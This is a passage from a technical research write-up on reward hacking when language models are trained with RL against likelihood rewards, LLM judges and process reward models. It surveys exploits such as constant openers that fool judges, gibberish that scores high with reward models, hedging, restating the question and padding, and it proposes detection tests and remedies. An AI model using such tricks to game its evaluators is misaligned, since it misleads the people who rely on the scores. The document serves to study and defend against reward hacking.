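The left side can't be larger, because a rule can output the best constant whatever the question is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) proves more generally that if one set of policies contains another, the larger set's worst-case gap between measured score and real quality is at least as big.

Suppose there are 100 questions, and a restatement adds 0.2 per token to the log-probability of its own question's answer but subtracts 0.05 when placed before any other question. Restating each question gains 0.2 per token on average. Using even the best single restatement for all 100 questions loses about 0.05, so a search for one fixed prefix would discard all of the restatements.

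Ranard's nearby-text control is a rule of this kind because it copies the text just before each equation, up to the forecast's character budget. Using a single paragraph for every equation would probably have helped much less.

The inequality compares the best members of two sets, but an optimiser may find neither. Wahi points out that a search over a larger set can miss an exploit that a more structured method finds quickly.

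### Policies that settled on a constant

Trained policies sometimes settle on a constant response. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes a training run in which a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". Zhao and colleagues then tested ten responses that contained no answer on five datasets. On questions from many subjects, the same judge accepted "Thought process:" 67.0% of the time and a single colon 49.2% of the time.

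The favourable reply from this scorer's judge is "yes" for every question, so one string that makes "yes" more likely can work on all of them. Under a likelihood reward, the target is the reference answer, which changes with the question, so a constant string would have to make many different targets more likely at once. *NOVER* reports the closest case for a likelihood reward, a collapse to a keyword naming the problem's discipline. Even there, the output follows a simple rule and isn't constant, because the keyword depends on the subject.

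Training may also favour exploits that work on many prompts, because all prompts share the policy's parameters and an update on one changes what the policy writes on the others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in a transformer that multiplied single digits. It had about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to compute the probability of every answer. For each of 64 prompts, the answer check accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. They varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the number of errors in the check.

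Before training, about 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over prompts. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when every prompt had its own wrong answer. When all prompts shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% after training, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, so the average doesn't show reliable growth. The contrast was much clearer with GRPO and groups of eight rollouts. There, the share fell by 10.3 percentage points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66.3 points with a shared one. The effect of sharing disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the model.

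One explanation of the result is that the effects of training on different prompts add up. Training on a prompt where the wrong answer passes makes that answer more likely on other prompts too, while training on a prompt where it fails makes it less likely, because it scores below average. The wrong answer tends to become more likely overall if the share of its probability that falls on prompts where it passes, weighted by how strongly the prompts affect each other, is larger than the policy's overall pass rate. Since the pass rate rises during training, an exploit can spread early and become less common later.

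The habit of restating the question might spread in the same way, even though the restated text differs for each prompt. Li and colleagues note that the effect depends on how the model computes a response. A policy probably restates every question through much the same internal process. Their experiment covers only identical two-digit strings, which they planted through earlier supervised training, so it is a prediction that the effect extends to rules such as "restate the question".

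A habit learned from a single training question can spread to other questions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a GRPO run on one example that gave high reward to bare final answers. Within 58 steps, the average response shrank from 510.7 to 45.7 tokens, and accuracy then fell on several other mathematics benchmarks.

### Instructions in the reasoning slot

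A policy that learns to list the options writes a list that the scorer can copy from. If a prefix search instead puts the words "list the options" where the reasoning would go, no list appears, because the scorer generates no text under teacher forcing. The same is true of "restate the question" or "state the units first".

An instruction has an effect when a model writes something after reading it. Wahi describes a system that automatically revised a defect-detection model's prompt. One revision led the model to adopt a judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's approval rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model's precision in identifying defects did not change. The same instruction in a scorer's reasoning slot would have had no explanation to improve.

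Expressions of doubt are an exception, because they can affect the scorer directly. A sentence such as "I am not sure which answer is right" might lead the scorer to spread its probability over more answers, even though no reasoning follows the sentence. That helps under a log-probability reward if the scorer was too confident.

In a hypothetical example, each question has four possible one-token answers, and half of the questions are easy. With an empty reasoning slot, the scorer always assigns a probability of 0.97 to its top answer and 0.01 to each of the others. The top answer is correct on 97% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, and when it is wrong, the other three are equally likely to be correct. The sentence of doubt changes the scorer's probabilities to 0.4 for the top answer and 0.2 for each of the others. The table gives the expected log-probability rewards.

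| Reasoning | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.17 | −2.78 | −1.47 |
| Doubt on every question | −0.94 | −1.33 | −1.13 |
| Doubt on hard questions only | −0.17 | −1.33 | −0.75 |

Adding the same hedging sentence to every question gains 0.34, nearly half of the 0.72 that a policy could gain by hedging only where doubt is warranted. A universal search could therefore find some hedging. But the sentence would gain little if the scorer's probabilities were already spread out, and under a probability reward it would lower the reward on both kinds of question.

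### Phrases that work only when complete

Greedy coordinate gradient, the token search used in the earlier examples, changes one token per round. Suppose the six-token phrase "It could be any of these" flattens the scorer's probabilities, but only when all six tokens are present. If the search started from exclamation marks, putting "It" in the first position or "these" in the last would not improve the score, so the search would not favor either change. Finding all six tokens by chance would mean trying up to 10²⁷ combinations with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

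The strings that Gabrielli and colleagues found are consistent with this. In one of their stories, the narrator has "many stories to tell" and the text continues "you. Would you like to hear them?" The search found a string containing "magic", "black name" and "never say" that lowered the continuation's loss from 17.22 to 12.99. Gabrielli and colleagues say that their attack strings don't convey the meaning of the continuation. Each fragment may have helped lower the loss by itself, and single swaps can build a string of such fragments.

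However, a real phrase rarely needs all its words to have any effect. "Answer" alone may have some of the effect of "The answer is", and the search can then add the other words one at a time. Some token searches also change every position at once. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) gave each position a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, adjusted all the distributions by gradient descent, and gradually forced each one towards a single token. Against one scorer, the resulting strings consisted mostly of formatting tokens and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus".

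Zhao and colleagues tried a few phrases by hand. That approach, a fluency penalty or a sensible starting phrase could find a fluent expression of doubt, but not a restatement tailored to each question.

### What the policy samples

Reinforcement learning can reward only text that appears in a rollout. Suppose a gibberish prefix has 20 tokens and the untrained policy gives each of them a probability of 1 in 100,000. The whole string has a probability of

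(10⁻⁵)²⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰

so no training run will ever produce it by chance. If a policy restates the question in 1% of its rollouts, the probability of at least one restatement in 32 samples is

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28

so the habit appears in more than a quarter of such groups. If exactly one of the 32 rollouts contains it, the habit raises the reward, and nothing else differs, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of about 5.6.

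Much rarer habits can also turn up over a whole run. The main VeriFree experiments used roughly 384,000 to 512,000 rollouts in all, so a habit with a one-in-a-million probability per rollout would have a 32% to 40% chance of appearing at least once.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, describe mathematically how the current frequency of an exploit affects its growth. They assume an answer check that accepts all correct responses and some wrong ones, and they treat training as a smooth process without sampling noise. Let p be the probability that the check accepts a response and h the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The log-odds of wrong against correct responses then change at the rate

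p(1 − p) × [leakage + h × D²]

D measures how much the parameter changes that would make wrong responses more likely differ from those that would make correct responses more likely. The second term is never negative, and for a given D it grows with h, so training reinforces an exploit more strongly when it is already common. For the gibberish string, h is practically zero.

Leakage is the part of the growth that doesn't depend on h, and it can be positive or negative. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted responses over correct ones. Training could therefore make a rare exploit more common before the policy has produced it often. This is more plausible for a fluent habit, such as stating an answer early, than for a particular string of unrelated tokens.

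### Reaching gibberish step by step

The figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ applies to a string that works only when all 20 tokens are present. If each odd token raised the reward by itself, a policy could learn them one at a time. If each rollout has 500 tokens of reasoning, a token with a probability of 1 in 100,000 at every position appears in about 0.5% of rollouts and about 15% of groups of 32. Training can therefore find single odd tokens, but whether it finds the whole string depends on whether incomplete strings raise the reward.

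Policies have drifted into broken text without being steered toward it. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports nonsensical text and unnecessary reasoning steps after training models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on scores for individual steps. Some *NOVER* runs ended in overlong, garbled reasoning under a likelihood reward.

Broken text can also be probable. In the experiment from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that gave a bonus for predictable responses, the average log-probability per token under the untrained policy rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while the response quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The untrained policy could predict the trained policy's repetitive text more easily than ordinary answers.

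A policy can gradually stop writing fluent prose if the reward rises along the way. The argument that a policy is unlikely to sample an exploit is strongest for strings that contain many improbable tokens and earn no reward until they are complete.

### What the divergence penalty adds

Many training programs subtract a KL penalty from the reward, equal to a weight β times the policy's divergence from the starting model. If the policy always does something that the starting model did with probability P, the divergence is at least −log P. The table compares the gibberish string with the 1% habit.

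| | Gibberish string | Fluent habit |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.01 |
| Divergence if the policy always writes it | 230 nats | 4.6 nats |
| Penalty with β = 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.0046 |
| Penalty with β = 0.1 | 23 | 0.46 |

Suppose either exploit raises a probability reward by 0.3. With the smaller weight, β = 0.001, this gain exceeds the penalty for both. Li and colleagues give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty, which multiplies each text's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results. A gain of 0.3 gives a factor of e³⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, more than enough to offset 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The penalty therefore wouldn't rule out the gibberish, and the theoretically best policy would write it almost every time. But training wouldn't reach that policy, because it would never sample the string.

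With β = 0.1, the factor is only e³, or about 20. The probability of the gibberish string stays near 10⁻⁹⁹, while that of the fluent habit rises from 1% to about 17%. Here the penalty alone would rule out the gibberish. It might not under a summed log-probability reward, which can differ by far more than 1 between rollouts. In the earlier proof example, the rewards of two rollouts differed by 60, well above the penalty of 23.

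Choosing the best of several samples also shows how far apart the two exploits are. Wahi quotes a bound under which picking the highest-scoring of n samples gives a distribution at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the original. The bound is about 2.5 nats for 32 samples, and reaching 230 nats would take at least 10¹⁰⁰ samples. Training can go further than one round of selection because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced.

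A small divergence doesn't guarantee a small exploit. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, of which the score overvalues only the second. A policy that moves 0.013 nats away and makes the second output more common exploits the score more than one that moves 0.280 nats away and makes it rarer. A divergence penalty can therefore keep a policy near ordinary prose and still allow exploits written in ordinary prose.

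### Three kinds of attack on process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues tested the same process reward models with fixed edits, token search and reinforcement learning. These models rate each step of a mathematical solution. The two Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the reward is their final rating. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so the reward is its lowest rating of any step.

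For the fixed edits, GPT-4o rewrote existing solutions, making some changes that should affect the score and others that should not. Rewording a solution changed the average score by only −0.01 for Qwen and −0.02 for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model. Changing the numbers in the question but not the solution lowered the average by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. Adding an invented assumption lowered it by 0.78 for Qwen and 0.15 for Skywork. Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork as the stricter scorer of solutions paired with the wrong question, but they report a larger average drop for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

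Tiwari and colleagues used token search to look for one string of 1, 50 or 100 tokens that raised the average reward of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. They then tested the string on eight solutions from AIME 2025. For reinforcement learning, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the 2024 problems, using only the scorer's ratings. Arrows in the table separate the reward before an attack from the reward after it. The search results are for the string length that earned the highest reward on the 2024 solutions.

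| Scorer | Search, 2024 solutions | Same string, 2025 solutions | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.237 → 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 | About 0.1 → above 0.8 | Peaked at 3–4% |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.287 → 0.352 | 0.320 → 0.389 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.658 → 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 | 1.0 within 100 steps | Fell to 0% |

On the Qwen model, the search failed but training succeeded completely. The policy ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence makes no mathematical claim, so the scorer has no error to detect.

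The policy's exploit was a constant, a short, fluent string that earned full reward on every training problem. A designer could have found it by trying common openers as complete responses. The exploit is therefore not an example of a rule that beats every constant, which counts against reading it as the failure that the argument predicts.

Second, the search and the policy could change different parts of the text. The search could only insert tokens between the question and the flawed solution, while the policy could leave out the solution altogether. Since the lowest-rated step sets the reward, the inserted string could help only by making the scorer rate the flawed step higher. The search did badly even within these limits, since its best 100-token string scored lower than inserting nothing. The result shows that an attack's success depends heavily on which text it may replace, but it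 provides little evidence about the effect of fluency.

Among the fixed edits, removing the question lowered the Qwen model's average score by only 0.07, compared with 0.85 for changing the numbers. The scorer seems to penalise contradictions more than a lack of progress, which also helps to explain the exploit, since an opener contradicts nothing.

Both attacks succeeded on the smaller Skywork model. The search needed a long string, reaching only 0.289 with one token and 0.576 with 50, so a search limited to 20 tokens would probably have made this scorer look much safer than it was. The trained policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of their reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the policy's solutions to the 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 after training and 0.472 after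 rewording, so rewording removed 43% of the gain from training.

Ordinary solutions had lost only 0.02 when GPT-4o reworded them, although that test used the larger Skywork model. This suggests that training can find wording effects that barely appear in existing text. The other 57% of the gain remained after rewording, but it may not reflect better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems stayed low.

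A process reward model, unlike a likelihood reward, rates the solution itself, so a policy can score well by avoiding mistakes. With a likelihood reward, the empty opener would leave the reference answer about as probable as it was without reasoning. That would improve the reward only if the policy's usual reasoning made the answer less likely, as it did on the long proofs of Kwiatkowski and colleagues.

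### Reinforcement learning that starts from gibberish

In the attack from *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, a fixed mapping replaces each token in the attacking model's text with another before a reward model scores it. In one setting, the mapping randomly shuffles the vocabulary. In the other, the token numbers stay the same, but the reward model's vocabulary assigns different text to them. Both mappings turn a sensible sentence into nonsense.

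Training was otherwise ordinary GRPO, with 64 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt, at most 2,048 tokens per response and no divergence penalty. The table shows results on 100 test prompts for the shuffled vocabulary against a Llama reward model. A response succeeds if it scores higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text given to the scorer | Average score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
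| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Shuffled responses before training | −18.15 | 1.125% |
| Shuffled responses after training | 43.78 | 100% |

When asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the trained attacker produced text that repeated "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule". This text scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. The two mappings also succeeded against a Qwen reward model, 92.9% and 97.9% of the time.

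Reinforcement learning can find gibberish when its samples already reach the scorer as gibberish. Each group of eight responses contained nonsense with different scores, so GRPO could reinforce the higher-scoring responses from the first step. Neither random tokens nor the shuffle alone scored well, so the high scores came from training.

Besides changing the samples, the shuffle left the policy with no fluent answers to return to. When a policy writes directly to a reward model, its fluent answers probably score well already, and a slightly garbled one would score lower. Training would then pull the policy back towards fluent prose before it could reach a high-scoring kind of nonsense. Both versions of the attack use a mapping, so the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of sampling.

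The shuffle experiment does show that GRPO can move far from ordinary prose. The shuffle replaces each token consistently, so where the scorer repeatedly received the same few strings, the attacker must have been repeating a few tokens of its own. The untrained attacker was probably very unlikely to write such text. Training reached it because the score rose gradually, and the calculation for an all-or-nothing string doesn't account for that gradual rise.

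Length also mattered with the other mapping, where the first 1,792 tokens of the responses scored about 7 on average and the full 2,048 tokens scored above 30. A search for a short prefix would have missed this exploit, even with a perfect optimiser.

Like the judges, these reward models aren't likelihood rewards, and their target is the same for every prompt. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what GRPO can find, but it doesn't show that likelihood rewards have such strings.

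### The optimiser and the search space

GRPO produced fluent openers when the policy's output went directly to the scorer, and gibberish when the output first passed through a mapping. The scorers differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that GRPO doesn't inherently favour fluent text. The text tends to stay fluent because training starts from a fluent policy and reinforces its samples, so training may miss a gibberish string that token search finds.

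Token search misses the fluent exploits for a different reason, mostly because of which strings it searches. The table sorts the strategies by whether one fixed string could have the same effect. These are deductions from the reward formulas and the design of the search.

| Strategy | Could one fixed string do it? | Why a token search may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Partly, by expressing doubt on every question | Single swaps may not assemble the phrase |
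| Listing options | Only where many questions share the same candidates | Most lists fit one question |
| Restating the question | No | Each question needs its own text |
| Answer fragments | Only fragments that many answers share, such as a common unit | Most fragments fit few answers |
| Dropping the reasoning | Yes, with an empty string | The search measures lift from an empty slot, so the gain counts as zero |
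| Padding | Yes, where the formula rewards length | The search keeps the length fixed |

A better optimiser would help the search find hedging and common answer fragments, because a suitable string exists for each. Using a different baseline would reveal the gain from dropping the reasoning, and searching over several lengths would reveal the gain from padding. No improvement to the optimiser would be enough to find restated questions and most lists, because the search would have to compare rules for producing strings instead of the strings themselves.

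## Tests that could reveal fluent exploits

A test can catch an exploit whose text changes with the question only if it scores text made for each question. A designer can copy such text from the prompt, fill in a template, select from the policy's own samples, or briefly train a policy and read its output, though none of these methods covers every strategy.

### Six tests against six strategies

The first table covers tests that need no text from the policy. A nearby-context control puts text from the prompt, such as a copy of the question, where the reasoning would go. A fine-tuned scorer is trained to predict reference answers without any reasoning. Ranard used versions of both for his equation forecasts.

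| Strategy | Universal-prefix search | Nearby-context control | Fine-tuned scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Partly. One sentence of doubt may help on many questions. | No. A hedge carries information that the control lacks. | Partly. It removes the gain from blanket doubt, but not from doubt that varies with the question. |
| Listing options | Rarely. Most lists fit one question. | No. The control contains no guesses. | No. A list supplies wording that the scorer may not predict. |
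| Restating the question | No. Each question needs its own text. | Yes. The control can be a copy of the question. | Mostly. Fine-tuning should already give most of a reminder's benefit. |
| Answer fragments | Rarely. Few fragments fit many answers. | Partly. It covers fragments that also occur in the prompt. | Mostly. Fine-tuning teaches routine wording. |
| Dropping the reasoning | No. The search measures lift from an empty slot. | Yes, if the designer also scores an empty slot. | Yes. If it predicts answers as well as the trained policy does, the reasoning adds nothing. |
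| Padding | No. The search keeps the length fixed. | Partly. Controls of several lengths show whether length pays. | No. It has no reasoning to lengthen. |

The remaining tests use text that the policy wrote or could have written. For the training run, "yes" means the exploit would be visible if training found it in time.

| Strategy | Highest-scoring of many samples | Templates filled in for each prompt | Short reinforcement-learning run |
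|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | No. A lucky commitment outscores a hedge. | Yes. A template can state the policy's own doubts. | Yes, through the gap between greedy and sampled accuracy. |
| Listing options | Rarely. Naming only the right answer usually wins. | Yes. A program can list answers that the policy sampled. | Yes, through a count of candidates. |
| Restating the question | Yes, if some samples do it. | Yes. A program can copy any question. | Yes, through overlap with the prompt. |
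| Answer fragments | Yes, if some samples add them to a right answer. | Yes, if the reference answer plays no part in filling them in. | Partly. A useful plan for the answer can look the same. |
| Dropping the reasoning | Yes, if some samples are short. | Yes. The template is empty. | Yes, through length. |
| Padding | Yes, if samples vary in length. | Yes. A program can add filler to existing reasoning. | Partly. Longer reasoning may also be better. |

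### Context controls let informative exploits pass

Ranard describes the lift he measures as roughly the mutual information between the forecast and the true continuation, which is how much one reveals about the other. His controls therefore test whether a forecast contains more information about the continuation than nearby text does, and any such information counts as legitimate.

A list of candidates that includes the right answer is very informative. In the earlier example with five-token answers, listing four candidates gave a lift of 0.96 per token over reasoning that named none, which a copy of the question probably wouldn't match. Hedging can also pass, because reasoning that accurately conveys the policy's beliefs gives the scorer all the policy's information about the answer.

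The designer objects to such text because the policy got credit without settling on an answer. To measure that, the designer has to compare the reward with the accuracy of the policy's single final answer, since a comparison with nearby text can't measure it.

### Selecting from samples and filling in templates

To select from samples, the designer has the untrained policy write many rollouts for each question, keeps the one with the highest reward, and checks which habits are unusually common in the selected rollouts. This takes much less compute than training, but it is a poor test for hedging because the reward already depends on the reference answer.

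Suppose the answer is B, and each of 32 rollouts commits to A with probability 0.4 or to B, C or D with probability 0.2 each. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one rollout names B and receives a log-probability of −0.03. A hedge that matches the policy's beliefs receives −1.61, so it almost never beats the best of the 32. But hedging has the higher average reward over many such questions, and training optimizes the average.

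A better use of the same samples is to compare, for each question, the average reward of rollouts that have a habit with the average of those that don't. If rollouts with the habit average higher, the leave-one-out method would reinforce the habit in the first update. For GRPO, the designer should average advantages instead of rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation can change the result. The habit may not be the cause of the higher reward, since rollouts that restate the question, for example, may also be more careful in other ways.

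Templates can test the habit's effect separately from the rest of the rollout. The designer adds a restatement or a list of answers to existing reasoning and scores it again. The listed answers should be sampled from the policy, because a list that always contains the reference answer would only test copying. A higher reward shows that the exploit works, but not that training would find it. If the reward doesn't rise, the policy might still find a wording that raises it.

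### Planting a loophole to test the training run

A training run that finds no exploit may have been too short. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) planted an exploit and measured how quickly models learned to use it during training. They trained two chat models based on Llama-3.1-8B, one that reasoned before responding and one that responded directly. A reward model scored the responses, and any response containing the word "absolutely" earned a bonus of 6.81, half a standard deviation of the reward. The table shows the share of rollouts that contained the word.

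| Training step | Direct responses | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

A designer who stopped training the direct model at step 40 would have found no sign of an exploit that became dominant in the next 60 steps. The reasoning model used the word less often at the start but learned it sooner, so a habit's initial frequency doesn't predict when it will spread. With only one run reported for each model, some of the difference in timing may be chance.

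The same method could test a pilot run with a likelihood reward. The designer would add a bonus for restating the question, since that text differs for every prompt, and make the bonus as large as the smallest gain worth detecting. If restating the question doesn't become more common during training, then finding no natural exploits in runs of the same length is only weak evidence that none exist.

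Bhaskar and colleagues also counted habits they had not planted. Compared with supervised training alone, reinforcement learning added 6.83 bullet points per response in the direct model and 3.10 in the reasoning model. Self-praise, such as calling a response comprehensive, rose by 11 percentage points in the direct model and 22 in the reasoning model. A pilot on one kind of model may therefore miss habits that another kind would learn.

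### Cutting the reasoning short

If the policy gets its reward from a shortcut, a small part of the reasoning may be enough to get the same reward. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called TRACE based on this idea. It cuts a piece of reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures the average reward at each cut. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept. Zhang and colleagues used a similar measure that tracked the model's confidence instead of its reward.

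For mathematics, Wang and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut. They trained Qwen2.5 models using answer checks with planted loopholes. One loophole disguised the correct answer as the problem's number, and another made the checker accept any negative value. With the negative-value checker, some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign before the result. The researchers counted a response as an exploit if its score exceeded the untrained policy's average.

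TRACE detected exploits better than large language models that judged the reasoning from its text. Performance was measured by F1, which combines missed exploits and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with leaked answers, TRACE came close to 1.0, while the judge levelled off near 0.7. On code, TRACE reached about 0.6 and the judge stayed below 0.1. Reasoning length did not help detect exploits, because it changed in similar ways with and without a loophole.

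Sorting responses by score can also help find an unknown loophole. Wang and colleagues leaked answers in about a quarter of the mathematics data, divided the responses into two clusters by their TRACE scores, and had a language model compare the clusters. The model correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole, but failed to do so when the clusters came from the judge's labels.

With a likelihood reward, the designer could compute the reward at each cut without sampling any answers. In the earlier example about the car's speed, the mean-token-probability reward was 0.49 with nothing useful in the reasoning and 0.81 with only the routine fragments. If a policy writes the fragments after a tenth of its reasoning and finds the speed only at the end, the area is about 0.78. If it finds the speed at the same point but never writes the fragments, the area is about 0.49. An early list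 or restatement should also raise the area, but so would solving an easy question quickly.

The threshold is a particular problem for fluent exploits. Wang and colleagues assume that the untrained policy has no exploits, and warn that the test loses sensitivity if it does. Some models already restate the question in most responses before training, so the threshold would include much of the effect. Hedging might not produce a visible rise at any point. If the policy stops reasoning altogether, there is no reasoning to cut, which is why Wang and colleagues had to leave out one of their code models.

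### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties of reasoning. The first is causal importance, which is how much the model's answer depends on what it wrote. Let pₖ be the probability of the model's own answer after the first k of T reasoning tokens. The measure is

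CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probabilities that is zero when they are equal. Suppose the answer's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.97. If this happens after 90% of the reasoning, CIR is about 0.32 with natural logarithms. If it happens after 10%, CIR is about 0.04.

The other property, sufficiency (SR), is whether another model can get the answer from the reasoning alone. A program first deletes the model's answer from the reasoning wherever it appears word for word. GPT-4o-mini then answers twice, once with the question and the remaining reasoning and once with only the remaining reasoning. SR is 1 if the two answers agree, even if both are wrong, and 0 otherwise.

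Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, with rewards based on answer checks. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, training the model to answer without reasoning gave about the same accuracy. On the others, reasoning improved accuracy by about 18 percentage points. The two measures can therefore help identify reasoning that no longer contributes to the answer, even when the reward has no likelihood term.

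These measures are less useful for telling reasoning from priming. A list placed just before the answer can have a high CIR because it greatly changes the answer's probability. A restated question can raise SR because GPT-4o-mini then has the question in both cases. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues anticipated this and built a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question. When they added SR to the training reward, the stricter measure rose too, so the improvement did not come only from repeating the question. Accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer check alone.

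Adding CIR to the reward also worked. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who expect that penalising early rewards would teach a model to hide its exploit until the end of the reasoning. But they did not test this, and the tasks in the CIR experiment had no planted loophole to hide. The extra computation is substantial in either case, since 64 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt and ten cuts per rollout add 5,120 evaluations to every training step.

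### A small training pilot

Ranard suggests a small reinforcement-learning pilot as a next step for his benchmark. The design proposed below is for question answering and uses settings similar to those of published experiments.

- **Policy:** an open instruction-tuned model with about 3 billion parameters, the size that Kwiatkowski and colleagues used.
- **Questions:** about 7,000 open mathematics questions with checkable results. Half of the prompts ask for the bare result and half for a full sentence, since lists and fragments should pay mainly on longer answers. Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable because they already print the candidates.
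- **Scorers:** a frozen model from another family computes the reward from the question and the reasoning. A second frozen model, from a third family, scores the same rollouts but has no influence on training.
- **Rewards:** sequence probability, mean token probability, log-probability per token, the same with a floor of −2, and an ordinary answer check for comparison.
- **Training:** 200 steps with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, repeated with three random seeds for each reward. The advantage rule should be the one planned for the full-scale run.

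This makes 15 runs and about 1.5 million rollouts, or about 600 million tokens if each rollout has 400. One more run with a planted bonus would show whether 200 steps are enough. Exploits that take more work need more training steps. When Wang and colleagues replaced a leaked answer such as 12 with a calculation such as 3×3+3, the model took more steps to learn to exploit it but eventually reached almost the same reward.

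Three seeds can still miss an exploit that only some runs find, as the wide spread among Li and colleagues' ten multiplication runs suggests.

Every ten steps, the designer should measure the following on 1,000 held-out questions:

- the reward under both scorers
- the accuracy of the policy's answers, both greedy and sampled, with a check that accepts equivalent forms
- the number of different candidate answers named in the reasoning
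- the share of the reasoning's five-word sequences that also occur in the prompt
- the length of the reasoning in tokens

With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the designer shouldn't read much into smaller changes.

### What each pattern would mean

Every pattern that suggests an exploit also has an innocent explanation. The last column gives a check that could help to decide between them.

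| Exploit | Pattern in the pilot | Innocent explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Log-probability reward rises, greedy accuracy stays flat and sampled accuracy lags behind it | The policy has become better calibrated | See whether the doubt falls on questions that it gets wrong |
| Listing options | More candidates, with reward rising faster than accuracy, mainly on full-sentence answers | The policy considers alternatives before choosing | Delete the rejected candidates, then score and answer again |
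| Restating the question | More overlap with the prompt and a higher reward, but no better accuracy | Rereading helps on some questions | Delete the restatement and see whether right and wrong answers lose probability equally |
| Answer fragments | The reward rises on routine tokens but not on decisive ones | The policy has learned the requested format | Score the decisive tokens separately |
| Dropping the reasoning | Length falls while the reward rises, and an empty slot scores about as well | The questions don't need written reasoning | Train the policy to answer directly and compare accuracy |
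| Padding | Length and reward rise while accuracy stays flat | The policy is checking its work | Replace the added text with filler of the same length |

Deleting text from finished reasoning is the most direct of these checks and resembles Tiwari and colleagues' rewording test. A model should also sample an answer from the edited reasoning, because a deletion that lowers both reward and accuracy may have removed something useful.

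If the reward rises under the training scorer but not under the second, the policy has probably found a peculiarity of the training scorer, although the second scorer might instead be too weak to follow the reasoning. A rise under both scorers does not rule out an exploit. Copying from a list is a general ability of transformers, so a list should raise the reward under both.

To look for habits that nobody had thought to count, Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini describe a model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, collect the traits that differed, and compare the two versions on each trait over 1,024 prompts. The same comparison between the likelihood and answer-check runs would show which habits the likelihood reward in particular encourages.

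### Remedies and their costs

The designer can change what the scorer receives, restrict what the policy may write, or change the reward. These entries are predictions from the reward formulas, since none of the cited experiments tested the remedies against these exploits.

| Strategy | Remove stated answers before scoring | Require one committed answer | Mix in sampled correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
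| Hedging | No effect | Works only if the commitment affects the score | Works if correctness has enough weight |
| Listing options | Works if every candidate goes | Stops an undecided list, but not a list followed by a choice | Same as for one committed answer |
| Restating the question | No effect | No effect | Reduces the gain |
| Answer fragments | Misses partial matches | No effect | Reduces the gain |
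| Dropping the reasoning | May make it worse | No effect | Helps where reasoning improves accuracy |
| Padding | No effect | No effect | Reduces the gain |
| Main cost | Damages correct reasoning | Penalises honest uncertainty | Needs an answer check and sampled answers |

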